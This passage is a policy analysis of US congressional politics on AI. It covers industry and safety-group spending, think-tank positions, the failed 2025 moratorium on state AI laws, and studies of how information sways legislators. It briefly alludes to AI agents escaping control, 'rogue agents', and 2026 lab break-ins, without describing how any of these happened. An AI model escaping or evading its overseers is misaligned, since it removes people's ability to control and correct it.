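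The Intercept also reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept. Zac Moffatt, who helps run the group, defended its goal in September but did not address disclosure. He said the group wanted the country to keep leading through innovation and "responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities".

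Industry advocates accuse the safety side of being backed by Anthropic's money, and say strict rules would help Anthropic against smaller rivals. This is hard to dismiss because Carson leads ARI, which lobbies on AI bills, and co-founded a committee that Anthropic funds. Aides who meet with him should know about both roles.

Torres's crib sheet gives speakers a reply to the claim that the warnings are hype. If companies only wanted investment, they would play down the risks, and some employees gave up millions of dollars to speak out. This is a decent answer about sincerity, but it doesn't address who gains from a particular rule. ControlAI can answer that better, because a ban on superintelligence would end Anthropic's main project. Audits would suit Anthropic more, since it already publishes a safety framework. But ARI spent June fighting a federal override of state laws, and the bill Anthropic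 drafted this fall would have overridden some of them, so ARI isn't simply repeating what Anthropic wants.

Leading the Future intends to spend again in the 2028 campaign. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that spent more than $1 million this year on campaigns against two House candidates, has promised to oppose candidates the AI industry backs (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

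## What do right-of-center think tanks tell Republican offices?

Republican aides who distrust both the industry's lobbyists and the safety groups can ask a right-of-center think tank, but these think tanks disagree about AI. Some of their analysts mostly want the government to leave AI alone. Others worry about China, about children, or about a government that doesn't understand the technology. In 2025 these disagreements helped defeat a plan to stop states from regulating AI.

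### The free-market case

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, gave the free-market argument to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on May 21, 2025. He made it in roughly five steps:

1. Congress mostly left personal computing and the internet alone in the 1990s. By 2022 the digital economy produced over $4 trillion in gross output and supported 8.9 million jobs.
2. Europe regulated its technology sector heavily and "decimated" it.
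3. American legislators were copying Europe, with more than 1,000 AI bills in less than five months. An entrepreneur in a dorm room can't keep up with hundreds of definitions and requirements.
4. Existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products already cover the harms that AI might cause.
5. So Congress should impose a "learning period moratorium" on state AI rules, while letting states enforce laws that apply to every technology.

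Thierer doesn't discuss catastrophic risk in his testimony. This omission matters most in the fourth step, which relies on product law. That law works well enough for a faulty car seat, which the maker can recall, but not for an engineered virus.

One of his precedents, a 2004 law that kept regulators from stifling commercial human spaceflight, also supports the opposite conclusion. The law held back rules to protect passengers, who choose to take the risk, but the government still licensed launches to protect people on the ground. Most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm are like the people on the ground, because they haven't chosen to take the risk.

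In a footnote on the growth that regulation could prevent, Thierer cites an Open Philanthropy report on whether advanced AI could cause explosive economic growth. If it could, the personal computer is a poor guide to AI's effects, including its harms.

Thierer addressed catastrophic risk in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), which recommended constant communication and cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies. According to the key points R Street published with the study, a global regulator would be unwise, and pauses in AI development are largely futile because no major power will restrict itself while its rivals keep working. Treaties and sanctions could still help with some malicious uses, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons.

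On the blog Technology Liberation Front (2020), Thierer wrote that some existential threats may be real, severe and probable enough to need binding law. He complained that people also use the term "existential" for much smaller risks. His argument about futility is reasonable against a worldwide pause, but it doesn't apply to measures like incident reporting, which one country can require without anyone else's agreement.

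The Abundance Institute, another free-market group, shares much of this view. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which its director of public policy wrote with Nirit Weiss-Blatt and an R Street analyst, describes the public reaction to AI as a panic with incentives behind it. It also says that AI raises serious issues.

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute concedes more about the danger, accepting in a 2026 column that more powerful models will inevitably carry additional risks. But he argued that if the government tightens its rules whenever a stronger model appears, the rules will only get harsher, which is a bad way to govern a promising technology. He is right that reacting to each release is bad policy, but Congress could avoid it by setting one standard in advance, such as the same tests for every model above a certain capability. His objection therefore applies more to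 improvised rules than to regulation in general.

### China

Analysts who approach AI as a national security issue care most about who controls it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) has listed the security problems with Chinese AI models, which many users find cheaper than American ones. His colleague James Pethokoukis summarized these problems in an essay excerpted in Instapundit's *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*.

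Users' data may go to servers in China, where it is subject to Beijing's National Intelligence Law. Someone could also tamper with a model's files before an American company downloads them. But Pethokoukis also thinks open models encourage competition, so he doesn't want to suppress them. He recommends targeted rules for AI in government systems, for sensitive data and for AI that major American platforms distribute. Such rules would help against spies but would do little to stop a criminal from downloading a capable Chinese model and using it to plan a cyberattack.

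Pethokoukis writes in the essay that the government can treat AI companies more or less normally if super-advanced AI isn't on the horizon, and he cites a survey in which five out of six AI technologists forecast that it isn't. A Republican aide might reasonably ask what the government should do if that forecast is wrong.

AEI therefore only partly agrees with the China hawks. Pethokoukis is just as worried about Washington's informal security reviews, which he says can delay a model with little public explanation and would be unworkable for a startup. The Hudson Institute, which works mainly on defense and foreign policy, and the America First Policy Institute, founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, focus more on security and treat AI largely as a contest with China.

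The security argument has made the most progress on chips. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped as of May. Lau and colleagues report that Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both support adding chip restrictions to the year-end defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The ban would not make an American lab's agents easier to control. It would also be a strict rule for Nvidia, so a Republican office can't follow both the China hawks and the free-market analysts on everything.

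### Children and families

Social conservatives start from what technology companies have already done. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, summarized their argument in the summer of 2025. She thought "Big Tech" might go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Until Congress passed the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

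The Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and children, and the American Principles Project, which campaigns on social issues, share Senator Marsha Blackburn's distrust of the industry. That distrust leads them to favor child-safety laws, limits on chatbots and freedom for states to act first. The argument for letting states act first depends on Congress continuing to do nothing, as it has so far.

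The Heritage Foundation is harder to classify. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's office named it among the conservative opponents of the 2025 moratorium. But Heritage is a general conservative think tank with a long history of opposing regulation, and its opposition to one provision isn't enough to classify it as a family-policy group.

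Blackburn's argument does not involve loss of control or biological weapons. Distrust of AI companies could still extend to those risks, because an aide who thinks companies misled parents about chatbots is unlikely to take a lab's word that its model can't escape. Josh Hawley, for example, wanted injured people to be able to sue AI companies in 2023, and he opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. The remedies apply less well to those risks. An age check that protects a 14-year-old from a chatbot has no effect on an agent inside a lab's own test.

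### A government that can't judge the technology

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) argues that advanced AI is a problem for the state itself. In 2023 he called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, a government effort that would bring together the labs' best researchers. The US-China commission later borrowed the comparison for a program to build artificial general intelligence, a very different goal.

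In 2026 Hammond made a more modest argument to Transformer, that lawmakers are "being forced to grapple with" AI whether or not they are ready, and that many of the people who understand it work for companies with a stake in the rules. Nvidia has plenty of chip experts, for instance, but he says its view of chip sales is "obviously prejudiced by their revenue strategy". He also thinks technical talent is especially scarce on the right. That is why FAI runs a course for conservative staff, and why his colleague Zach Graves has argued for a new Office of Technology Assessment.

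A Republican office can accept this argument without deciding how likely a catastrophe is, which probably makes it a good one for a divided party. But it leaves open the hardest question. Even an office that understood a lab's test results would still have to decide whether the government should be able to block the model. There is also some tension between Hammond's warning about companies and FAI's trips to San Francisco to hear from them.

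### Who pays for the think tanks

Most think tanks are charities under tax law. They report their large donors to the Internal Revenue Service but can remove the names from the public copy. Foundations have to list the grants they make, so a patient reporter can trace that money. Gifts from companies and individuals are much harder to find unless someone chooses to disclose them.

The industrialist Charles Koch co-founded Cato, Joseph Coors of the brewing family helped start Heritage, and insurers were among R Street's early supporters. An aide can't tell from this history whether an AI company pays for a think tank's AI work today. The easiest way to find out is to ask the analyst and notice whether the answer is vague.

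Critics sometimes judge a think tank by its argument instead of its funding. The New York State Senate's website carries *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an article that calls Thierer's case for overriding state laws "the Big Tech position". The position suits the large companies, but that isn't evidence they paid for it. In June 2026 the press reported that the White House might offer technology firms some preemption of state laws if they supported a package of online safety bills. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) urged the firms to reject the deal, because Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow thought the safety bills violated the Constitution.

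### How the ideas reach an office

Thierer testified to Congress on AI at least five times between March 2024 and September 2025. He first spoke at a House Oversight hearing called "White House Overreach on AI" (Thierer 2024), then to the Joint Economic Committee in June 2024. In April 2025 he discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, before a science subcommittee chaired by Jay Obernolte. He testified at the Energy and Commerce hearing in May and at a House Judiciary hearing in September called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?"

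The majority party chooses most of the witnesses at a hearing, and the hearings' titles suggest that the chairs had already made up their minds. An invitation shows that the chair likes a witness's argument, but the argument may not have changed anything. Testifying still puts the argument on the record, with footnotes that an aide can reuse. The House Judiciary Committee also heard in September from Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, Thierer's co-author, so two of its witnesses made much the same case.

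Think tanks also send offices material directly. While Congress was debating the moratorium, Frazier and Thierer (2025) answered basic questions about the provision in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* and promised to update the answers as events developed. An aide who had to defend the provision to constituents could copy from it. A think tank can go further and write a model bill, finished legislative text that needs only a sponsor. As far as press accounts show, R Street mainly contributed the idea for the moratorium and the precedents for it.

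People also move among these organizations and Congress. Aubrey Wilson, who now trains congressional offices to use AI, has worked for House members, a House committee and R Street. Graves, now at FAI, and Kevin Kosar, now at AEI, both wrote for R Street in 2018. Former staff who wrote hearing memos know how long a memo should be and which aide will read it.

Some think tanks also suggest candidates for jobs. Heritage built a database of potential appointees for its Project 2025, and Brooke Rollins and Linda McMahon led the America First Policy Institute before joining Trump's cabinet. Think tanks are also an obvious place for Republican committee aides who lose their jobs this winter to work until their party next wins a majority.

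### The moratorium of 2025

Thierer proposed a learning period for AI on R Street's website in May 2024. A few days later, he repeated the idea to the Joint Economic Committee as part of what he called an "AI Opportunity Agenda" (Thierer, 2024). On April 3, 2025, he recommended it to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer, 2025).

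By mid-May the committee had added a moratorium to the Republican budget bill, which the Senate could pass with a simple majority. The moratorium would bar state and local governments from enforcing their own rules on AI or automated decision systems for ten years. Barrie Tabin (2025), testifying for the National Conference of State Legislatures, warned that this would block laws in both Republican and Democratic states, including some in effect for years.

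Obernolte told critics to "read the freaking bill", because it would still let states enforce any law that didn't specifically target AI, according to The Washington Times (2025). He was right about general consumer laws. But California, New York and Illinois have since adopted laws on severe risks that apply only to AI developers. The bill would have stopped the states from enforcing those laws, and Congress had no federal safety rules to replace them.

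R Street probably gave the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, a way to do something he already wanted to do, which is close to what Hall and Deardorff would predict. Two news stories that R Street reposted, *A bid to bar states from regulating AI is getting pushback* and *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, credit Thierer with the proposal, and the timing of his April filing fits. His better-known testimony in May can't have persuaded the committee, which had already approved the measure. But Guthrie had said in March, nine days before the filing, that America shouldn't "regulate like Europe or California regulates". OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz were also pressing for relief from state rules that spring.

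The Senate changed the provision twice before removing it. Senate rules bar budget bills from including policies that have little to do with the budget, so Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a "temporary pause" that states would have to accept to get extra federal broadband money (Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*). The Senate parliamentarian allowed this, but 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it.

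On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a shorter version. It would have lasted five years and applied to states that wanted a share of $500 million in AI infrastructure funding, with exceptions for child-safety laws. Thierer called the compromise "a much-needed measure", according to Reason. Blackburn withdrew her support late on Monday. Early on Tuesday, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it (Daily Caller News Foundation).

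That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz must have been among the 99, though he had spent weeks defending the provision. The deal had already collapsed on Monday night, and the vote mainly confirmed that.

Several groups have been credited with getting the Senate to drop the moratorium on state AI regulation. Mike Davis, who founded the conservative Article III Project, said his group and Steve Bannon's *War Room* show "sprang into action" after Google and Meta thought they had won, according to The Dallas Express. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America credited a coalition that included the Teamsters and the National Association of Evangelicals (The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*, 2025). Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders called it a "monumental win" for Republican governors. Parents whose children had died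 after online harms also wrote to lawmakers. One parent, Megan Garcia, said the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

Davis's account fits the timing best, since Blackburn changed her mind within about a day. But she had opposed the moratorium before she made the deal, so her allies may only have talked her back into her original position. The reasons she gave were about children, musicians and other creators, and conservatives, so Republicans preserved the states' power to regulate frontier models almost by accident.

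### Since the moratorium failed

R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) soon offered a fallback, arguing that states should leave the largest frontier models to Washington. In December 2025, Trump revived the broader effort against state AI laws without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them. The order also cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, much as Cruz had tried to do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

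In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, wrote that the request's section on innovation was essentially the plan its side had promoted for years. The group has an interest in claiming credit, but the section does match the free-market position, since it opposes a new AI regulator and relies on existing agencies. Blackburn wrote her own bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which Thierer attacked. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, another free-market group, said the bill was Trumpian only in name.

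Free-market analysts have also criticized the Trump administration. After the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to the "escalation of government intervention", although they disagreed with Anthropic's approach to regulation (R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, 2026).

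The summer's break-ins don't seem to have moved the R Street Institute toward stricter rules. In late September it published *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), in which Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence. The bill includes prison terms of up to 20 years, an open-ended pause and a cabinet department for AI. Thierer and Thielman also saw a contradiction, because Sanders wants the public to own half of the frontier companies while a pause would reduce those companies' earnings. That is a fair point about his budget plans, but someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would willingly give up the revenue.

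Cato has moved somewhat further toward accepting federal regulation. In October, Londoño (2026) responded in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* to a plan from Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Her plan calls for enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. He said a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrode state laws. After the midterms, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) was open to a narrow law on frontier safety, with a clear threshold for catastrophic risk and review by the courts. He reasoned that any bill has to survive Trump's veto, which gives Democrats a reason to keep its requirements light.

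Thierer was more pessimistic in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026). He predicted that Democrats would prefer investigations and subpoenas to working with the White House, and that states would keep adding laws.

Some Republicans who dislike preemption also want the federal government to handle catastrophic AI risks. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said on December 1 that states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He still plans to bring back a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. In July, the AI safety advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign to build conservative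 support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

Fiefia and Londoño could probably both accept a federal law limited to catastrophic risk if it left child-safety laws alone and overrode state rules on frontier models. The FRONTIER Act was originally close to that. But in November Lori Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. That would satisfy many of the people who fought the 2025 moratorium, but it would remove the national standard that Londoño considers essential. As of December 1, Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

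## Do these sources change what legislators think or do?

R Street can point to an idea its analyst promoted that passed the House in 2025, and ControlAI can point to briefings with over 100 members and staff. These are quite different achievements, though people in Washington call both influence. A source may get into an office, convince someone there, change the member's position, or change a law.

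| Claim | Evidence it needs | What people often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| The source gained access | Calendars, attendance lists, travel forms | The group's own count of its meetings |
| Someone believed it | What the member or aide thought before and after, ideally in private | A friendly quotation |
| The member changed position | Votes, cosponsorships and statements before and after, compared with those of similar members who never heard from the source | Support from a member who already agreed |
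| A law changed | Drafts showing when the wording went in, and a reason to think it wouldn't have gone in anyway | A resemblance between the law and the group's proposal |

A source can change opinions in Congress without changing what legislators do, or the reverse. In Hall and Deardorff's model, a lobbyist helps improve an ally's bill without changing the ally's opinions. Even if an aide believes a briefing on bioweapons, her boss might still vote with the party.

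Experts' access to legislators is easier to show than their effect on what legislators think or do. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group thanked more than 150 experts for taking part in the AI Insight Forums and credited the forums with improving its understanding of AI policy. But the senators' roadmap contained only weak versions of what the most worried scientists had proposed.

### Getting an office's attention

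*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested what makes legislative offices respond to outreach. In late 2021, the two Purdue University researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, sending each one of six messages at random. Each message told a story, offered expert information with fact sheets, or, for comparison, gave only background on the think tank, and each stressed either technological competition or the ethics of AI. The emails invited legislators to a webinar that December.

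Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the background message and stories raised it by 34 percent, effects they consider about equal. These are relative increases, so if 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the background message, about 13 would have responded to a story. In both parties, messages about ethics did as well as messages about economic competition.

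*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers' own summary, gives two examples of the stories. One was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Neither is about catastrophic risk. A story about an engineered virus might interest more offices than these did, or it might make the sender look like a crank.

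The results may also not apply to Congress for other reasons. The emails went out about a year before ChatGPT appeared, when a message about AI was still a novelty, and offices in states with less experience of AI legislation responded more. That suggests congressional aides, who now get such invitations all the time, would respond less. But better-staffed legislatures engaged more than part-time ones, and Congress has far more staff than any state legislature. It's hard to say which of these differences would matter more.

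A click mainly shows that somebody was curious. Schiff and Schiff didn't measure whether anyone changed their opinion of AI or voted differently.

### Being believed

The Public Affairs Council, a professional association for people who handle companies' relations with government, surveyed 173 congressional and federal employees online for *Surround Sound*, asking which sources they trusted. Associations Now reported the results in *Associations, Think Tanks Have a Leg Up in Advocacy Game* (2019).

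| Source | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
| GAO | 90% |
| CRS | 88% |
| Federal agencies | 86% |
| Trade associations | 80% |
| Think tanks | 79% |
| Lobbyists | 61% |
| Individual businesses | 59% |
| Online sources unconnected to the media | 55% |

Congress's own agencies rank first, but they say comparatively little in public about catastrophic risk. Trade associations scored about 20 points higher than the businesses that fund them, so a company arguing against audits would probably do better to have its association send the memo.

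The survey is small and dates from 2019. It mixed congressional aides with agency employees and included no questions about AI. An older George Washington University survey of nearly 3,000 congressional staff and lobbyists produced a similar ranking. According to Roll Call, 55 percent of Hill aides called information from CRS "very valuable", the highest share for any source, and academic and issue experts came next. When lobbyists guessed what aides valued, CRS wasn't in their top five. GW Today's *Credibility on Capitol Hill* reported that credible information was more likely than a donation to get an office's attention. This may be true, but few aides would tell a researcher that donations worked better.

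Aides don't always use the sources they trust, often because they don't have time. *Washington's Media Maze*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a survey that asked Hill staff where they would look for information. Given two hours, they overwhelmingly chose major news sites and an internet search, and only about 10 percent mentioned an academic expert. Given a couple of days, about 65 percent named think tanks and academics. When Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his frontier AI bill by unanimous consent, an aide who had heard about it that morning would probably have searched the web.

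Trust also depends on party. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, followed up the email experiment with a survey that asked state legislators to rank seven kinds of sources on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats gave more weight to the federal government, international bodies and academics. On narrower questions, such as AI's ethical effects or its importance for security, both parties ranked academics second or third. Only 129 legislators answered, about 2 percent of those invited, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

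### Changing a position

Some of the best evidence that information can move legislators comes from outside AI. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) reports an experiment in an unnamed Southern state. He randomly chose which state legislators would receive research on pending bills, so the recipients didn't select themselves. Legislators did respond to what they learned, and the interviewer for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* therefore introduced the results as "an optimistic account of lawmakers".

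Legislators are easier to persuade on state bills about which they have no firm opinion. A Republican senator deciding about preemption in 2027 will already know what President Trump, the governor and several donors want, so a briefing would have much less influence. Incident reporting by frontier labs may be more like the state bills Zelizer studied, because fewer members have taken a position on it.

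The same interview covered research on how expertise spreads. When a legislator moves to a new committee in the middle of a term, the colleagues who usually cosponsor bills with him start voting with him more often on that committee's subjects. Counting briefings can therefore understate influence as well as exaggerate it. A lab that convinces Jay Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in AI, may also win over Republicans who have never met its lobbyists.

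Citations in policy documents show how each party uses science, but not whether it changed legislators' minds. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2024), published in *Science* in 2025, found that policy documents cite science about six times as much as they did 25 years earlier, and that the parties use it very differently. The researchers linked documents from congressional committees and ideological think tanks to a database of 122 million scientific publications, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern Study Finds Science Used Differently by Policymakers in Different Parties* (2025).

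Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones, according to the passage quoted in IFLScience's *Dramatic Differences Exist In How Republicans And Democrats Use Science When Policymaking*. The estimate compares the same committee under each party and adjusts for changes over the years, so Democrats caring more about science-heavy committees doesn't fully explain the gap. KRCU Public Radio (2025) reported a gap of about fivefold among think tanks.

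The parties also rarely cite the same papers. In a follow-up described in Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, Furnas and his colleagues counted 424,199 references to 191,244 papers, and both sides had cited only 6.7 percent of the papers. This figure probably makes the split look somewhat worse than it is. The average paper had just over two citations, so many must have had only one, and a paper cited once can't have been cited by both sides.

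These figures cover every subject and stop in 2021 or 2022, before most of the research on frontier AI existed. They also don't show that either party learned anything from what it cited. Dashun Wang, one of the researchers, raised the possibility that people use science selectively to support what they already believe. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary of a study of congressional staff and fellows, suggests the same. For example, an aide whose boss has already decided to oppose an AI bill may look for a paper that supports that position.

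When Democrats take over the committees in January, the papers in the committees' AI hearing records will probably change, because the new chairs will hire different staff and call different witnesses. Someone who compared the records from 2026 and 2027 might conclude that the committees had come to see AI differently, even if no returning member had changed her mind.

Two Colorado bills offer weak evidence that academics' support may influence legislators. In 2021 the legislature debated a bill on AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two agents testified against it or asked for large exemptions, twelve advocacy groups testified for it, and no academics testified. It passed on party lines. In 2022 six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, which won more Republican votes than the insurance bill.

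Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics may help explain the difference. But the 2021 bill affected insurers that wanted to use AI, and only two witnesses opposed the 2022 bill. Republicans may also worry more about police surveillance than about insurance. The bills differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the academics' effect.

### Changing a law

The public record sometimes shows a bill changing. In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill that would have required algorithms that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial to be free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, who supported the bill, urged the committee to secure transparency even if it did nothing else. After the bill narrowly passed committee, its sponsor offered to amend it. The final version dropped the bias requirement,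 kept public access to the data, and passed unanimously.

Jacobson and colleagues could trace this through the hearings and successive versions of the bill, but they can't tell how much Clayton's argument influenced the sponsor and how much a shortage of votes did. Tracing influence is harder in Congress because committee staff usually negotiate the text in private. Outsiders know what Anthropic's draft bill contained only because someone gave it to the press.

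The best study of industry's influence on AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), is based on 17 interviews with policy experts who had seen that influence, including a congressional staffer and a former one. The researchers held the interviews in January and February 2024 and didn't approach anyone working at a company that develops general-purpose AI. They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and harms the public interest, which excludes heavy lobbying alone and bad laws that companies had nothing to do with.

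The table gives the six mechanisms their interviewees named most often, with the closest match in Congress so far.

| Mechanism | Interviews | What people have seen in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems get discussed | 15 | Executives urging senators in 2025 to help America beat China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying reports, dinners, private meetings, a company's draft bill |
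| Academic capture: shaping research through money or access to computers | 10 | Industry-linked speakers at Stanford's boot camp |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 | Members apparently learning of the 2026 break-ins from the news |
| Status: deference to famous or technically skilled people | 7 | About 60 House members at dinner with Sam Altman in 2023 |
| Media capture | 7 | Little that is specific to Congress |

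Advocacy is the only one of these kinds of influence that the record fully documents, and it documents the activity rather than the result. The case for agenda-setting is less clear because Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, already wanted to talk about winning the AI race. News of the break-ins came late, which matches what interviewees said about companies controlling information, though the companies may have told party leaders privately. The influence executives had through their status has partly reversed, since by October 2026 members of both parties treated them as a liability.

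The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also described lobbying for AI companies by former congressional staff as pervasive. One recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer had become a public policy executive at Microsoft. But the experts disagreed about how much this revolving door has mattered for AI policy so far.

Most interviewees worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which critics had accused Altman of doing in 2023. One interviewee thought that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most also did not think that American policy was already captured, but the interviews took place in early 2024, before the moratorium fight and the large election spending, so some might answer differently now.

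The study excludes influence by groups outside industry, so it can't help settle the charge that a foundation steered Congress through its fellows. Kevin Wei, who conducted the interviews, was a fellow at RAND, which has taken money from the same foundation. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but RAND's critics would expect a study by someone with his background to focus on corporate influence.

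*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, makes nearly the opposite argument, that a hurried law can itself lead to capture because lawmakers who know little about a technology ask the dominant companies for help. Both concerns are reasonable, but if a strict law and the absence of a law both count as proof of capture, then capture can't explain either outcome. Testing for capture would require naming in advance a clause that a company wants and the public would reject, then finding drafts, emails or witnesses that connect the company to the clause.

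In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests about AI, using language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, after adjusting for length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This runs against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material.

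Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in its comments alone. They are right to keep the conclusion narrow, because the comments went to agencies rather than Congress, and a company that can get a meeting has less need to cite sources in a comment. Tran and colleagues also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies cited a public comment, they made no change to the binding text. A senator who quotes an expert in a speech may likewise be doing little more than acknowledging the expert.

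### Other reasons to change one's mind

Suppose a senator who had shown little interest in AI began asking about loss of control in September 2026. ControlAI might have briefed her in June. By September she would also have read about the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation, and her office might have received many messages from constituents. She might have been up for reelection, and her aide might have just returned from Stanford. Several groups could claim credit for her interest, though it might have had another cause.

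**News.** *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, also published in *Science*, reports a randomized experiment with news coverage. The coverage led to 13,166 extra Twitter posts about a broad policy area over a week. That total is about 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume, or an increase of roughly 9 percent a day. The experiment measured public conversation, not legislators' opinions, but the result makes it more likely that a week of stories about rogue agents reached Congress through voters.

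**Constituents.** *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024) examines whether the public influences whether policymakers see AI as an economic, geopolitical or ethical issue. Public opinion often reaches members through their staff. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2019) surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they systematically misjudged what their constituents wanted. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information were further off.

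Advocates can therefore influence what a member thinks voters want, even if they never change her view of AI. Staff who already held conservative views may also have sought out those groups, and because the survey is observational, it can't fully separate the two explanations.

Elections can change Congress's policy without any member changing her mind. If the Senate passes an incident-reporting bill in 2027 after Cruz blocked one in 2026, the simplest explanation will be that Democrats won seats. A researcher could remove this effect by studying only members who served in both Congresses, though returning Republicans will also be responding to their party's losses.

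Using a chatbot could make a member of Congress find warnings about powerful AI more convincing or less, and nobody seems to have studied which is more common. Chatbots are also a source of information, and an aide who asks ChatGPT or Claude to summarize a frontier AI bill is relying on a product of a company that the bill would regulate.

### Who chooses whom

Even without these other explanations, comparing offices that met with a group to offices that didn't would be misleading, because legislators pick the people they listen to and advocates pick the legislators they think they can help.

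A safety group could honestly report that the offices it briefed were more than twice as likely to support a bill, even if its briefings had no effect. For example, if 40 of 100 offices are already worried about AI, the group might meet with 30 of them and 10 of the others. If half of the worried offices and a tenth of the others would cosponsor the bill regardless, 16 of the 40 offices that had a meeting would sign on (40 percent), compared with 10 of the 60 that didn't (about 17 percent).

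The bias can also make a briefing seem less effective than it is. If a group mainly briefs the most skeptical offices, an effective briefing may look useless because those offices still support the bill less often than others do.

Comparing the same offices before and after a meeting accounts for where each began, but it doesn't fully isolate the meeting's effect. The offices that had meetings were already worried, so news of a break-in might alarm them more than it alarms other offices.

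A group that has more invitations than it can accept could get a much better answer by choosing at random which offices to brief first. Suppose 60 offices agree to a briefing on frontier AI, and the group briefs 30 of them in February and the other 30 in May. In March and April, somebody outside the group compares the two sets of offices by their cosponsorships, letters and hearing questions, and asks aides in confidence what they think. All 60 offices wanted the briefing and saw the same news, so neither eagerness nor news coverage can explain a difference between the two sets.

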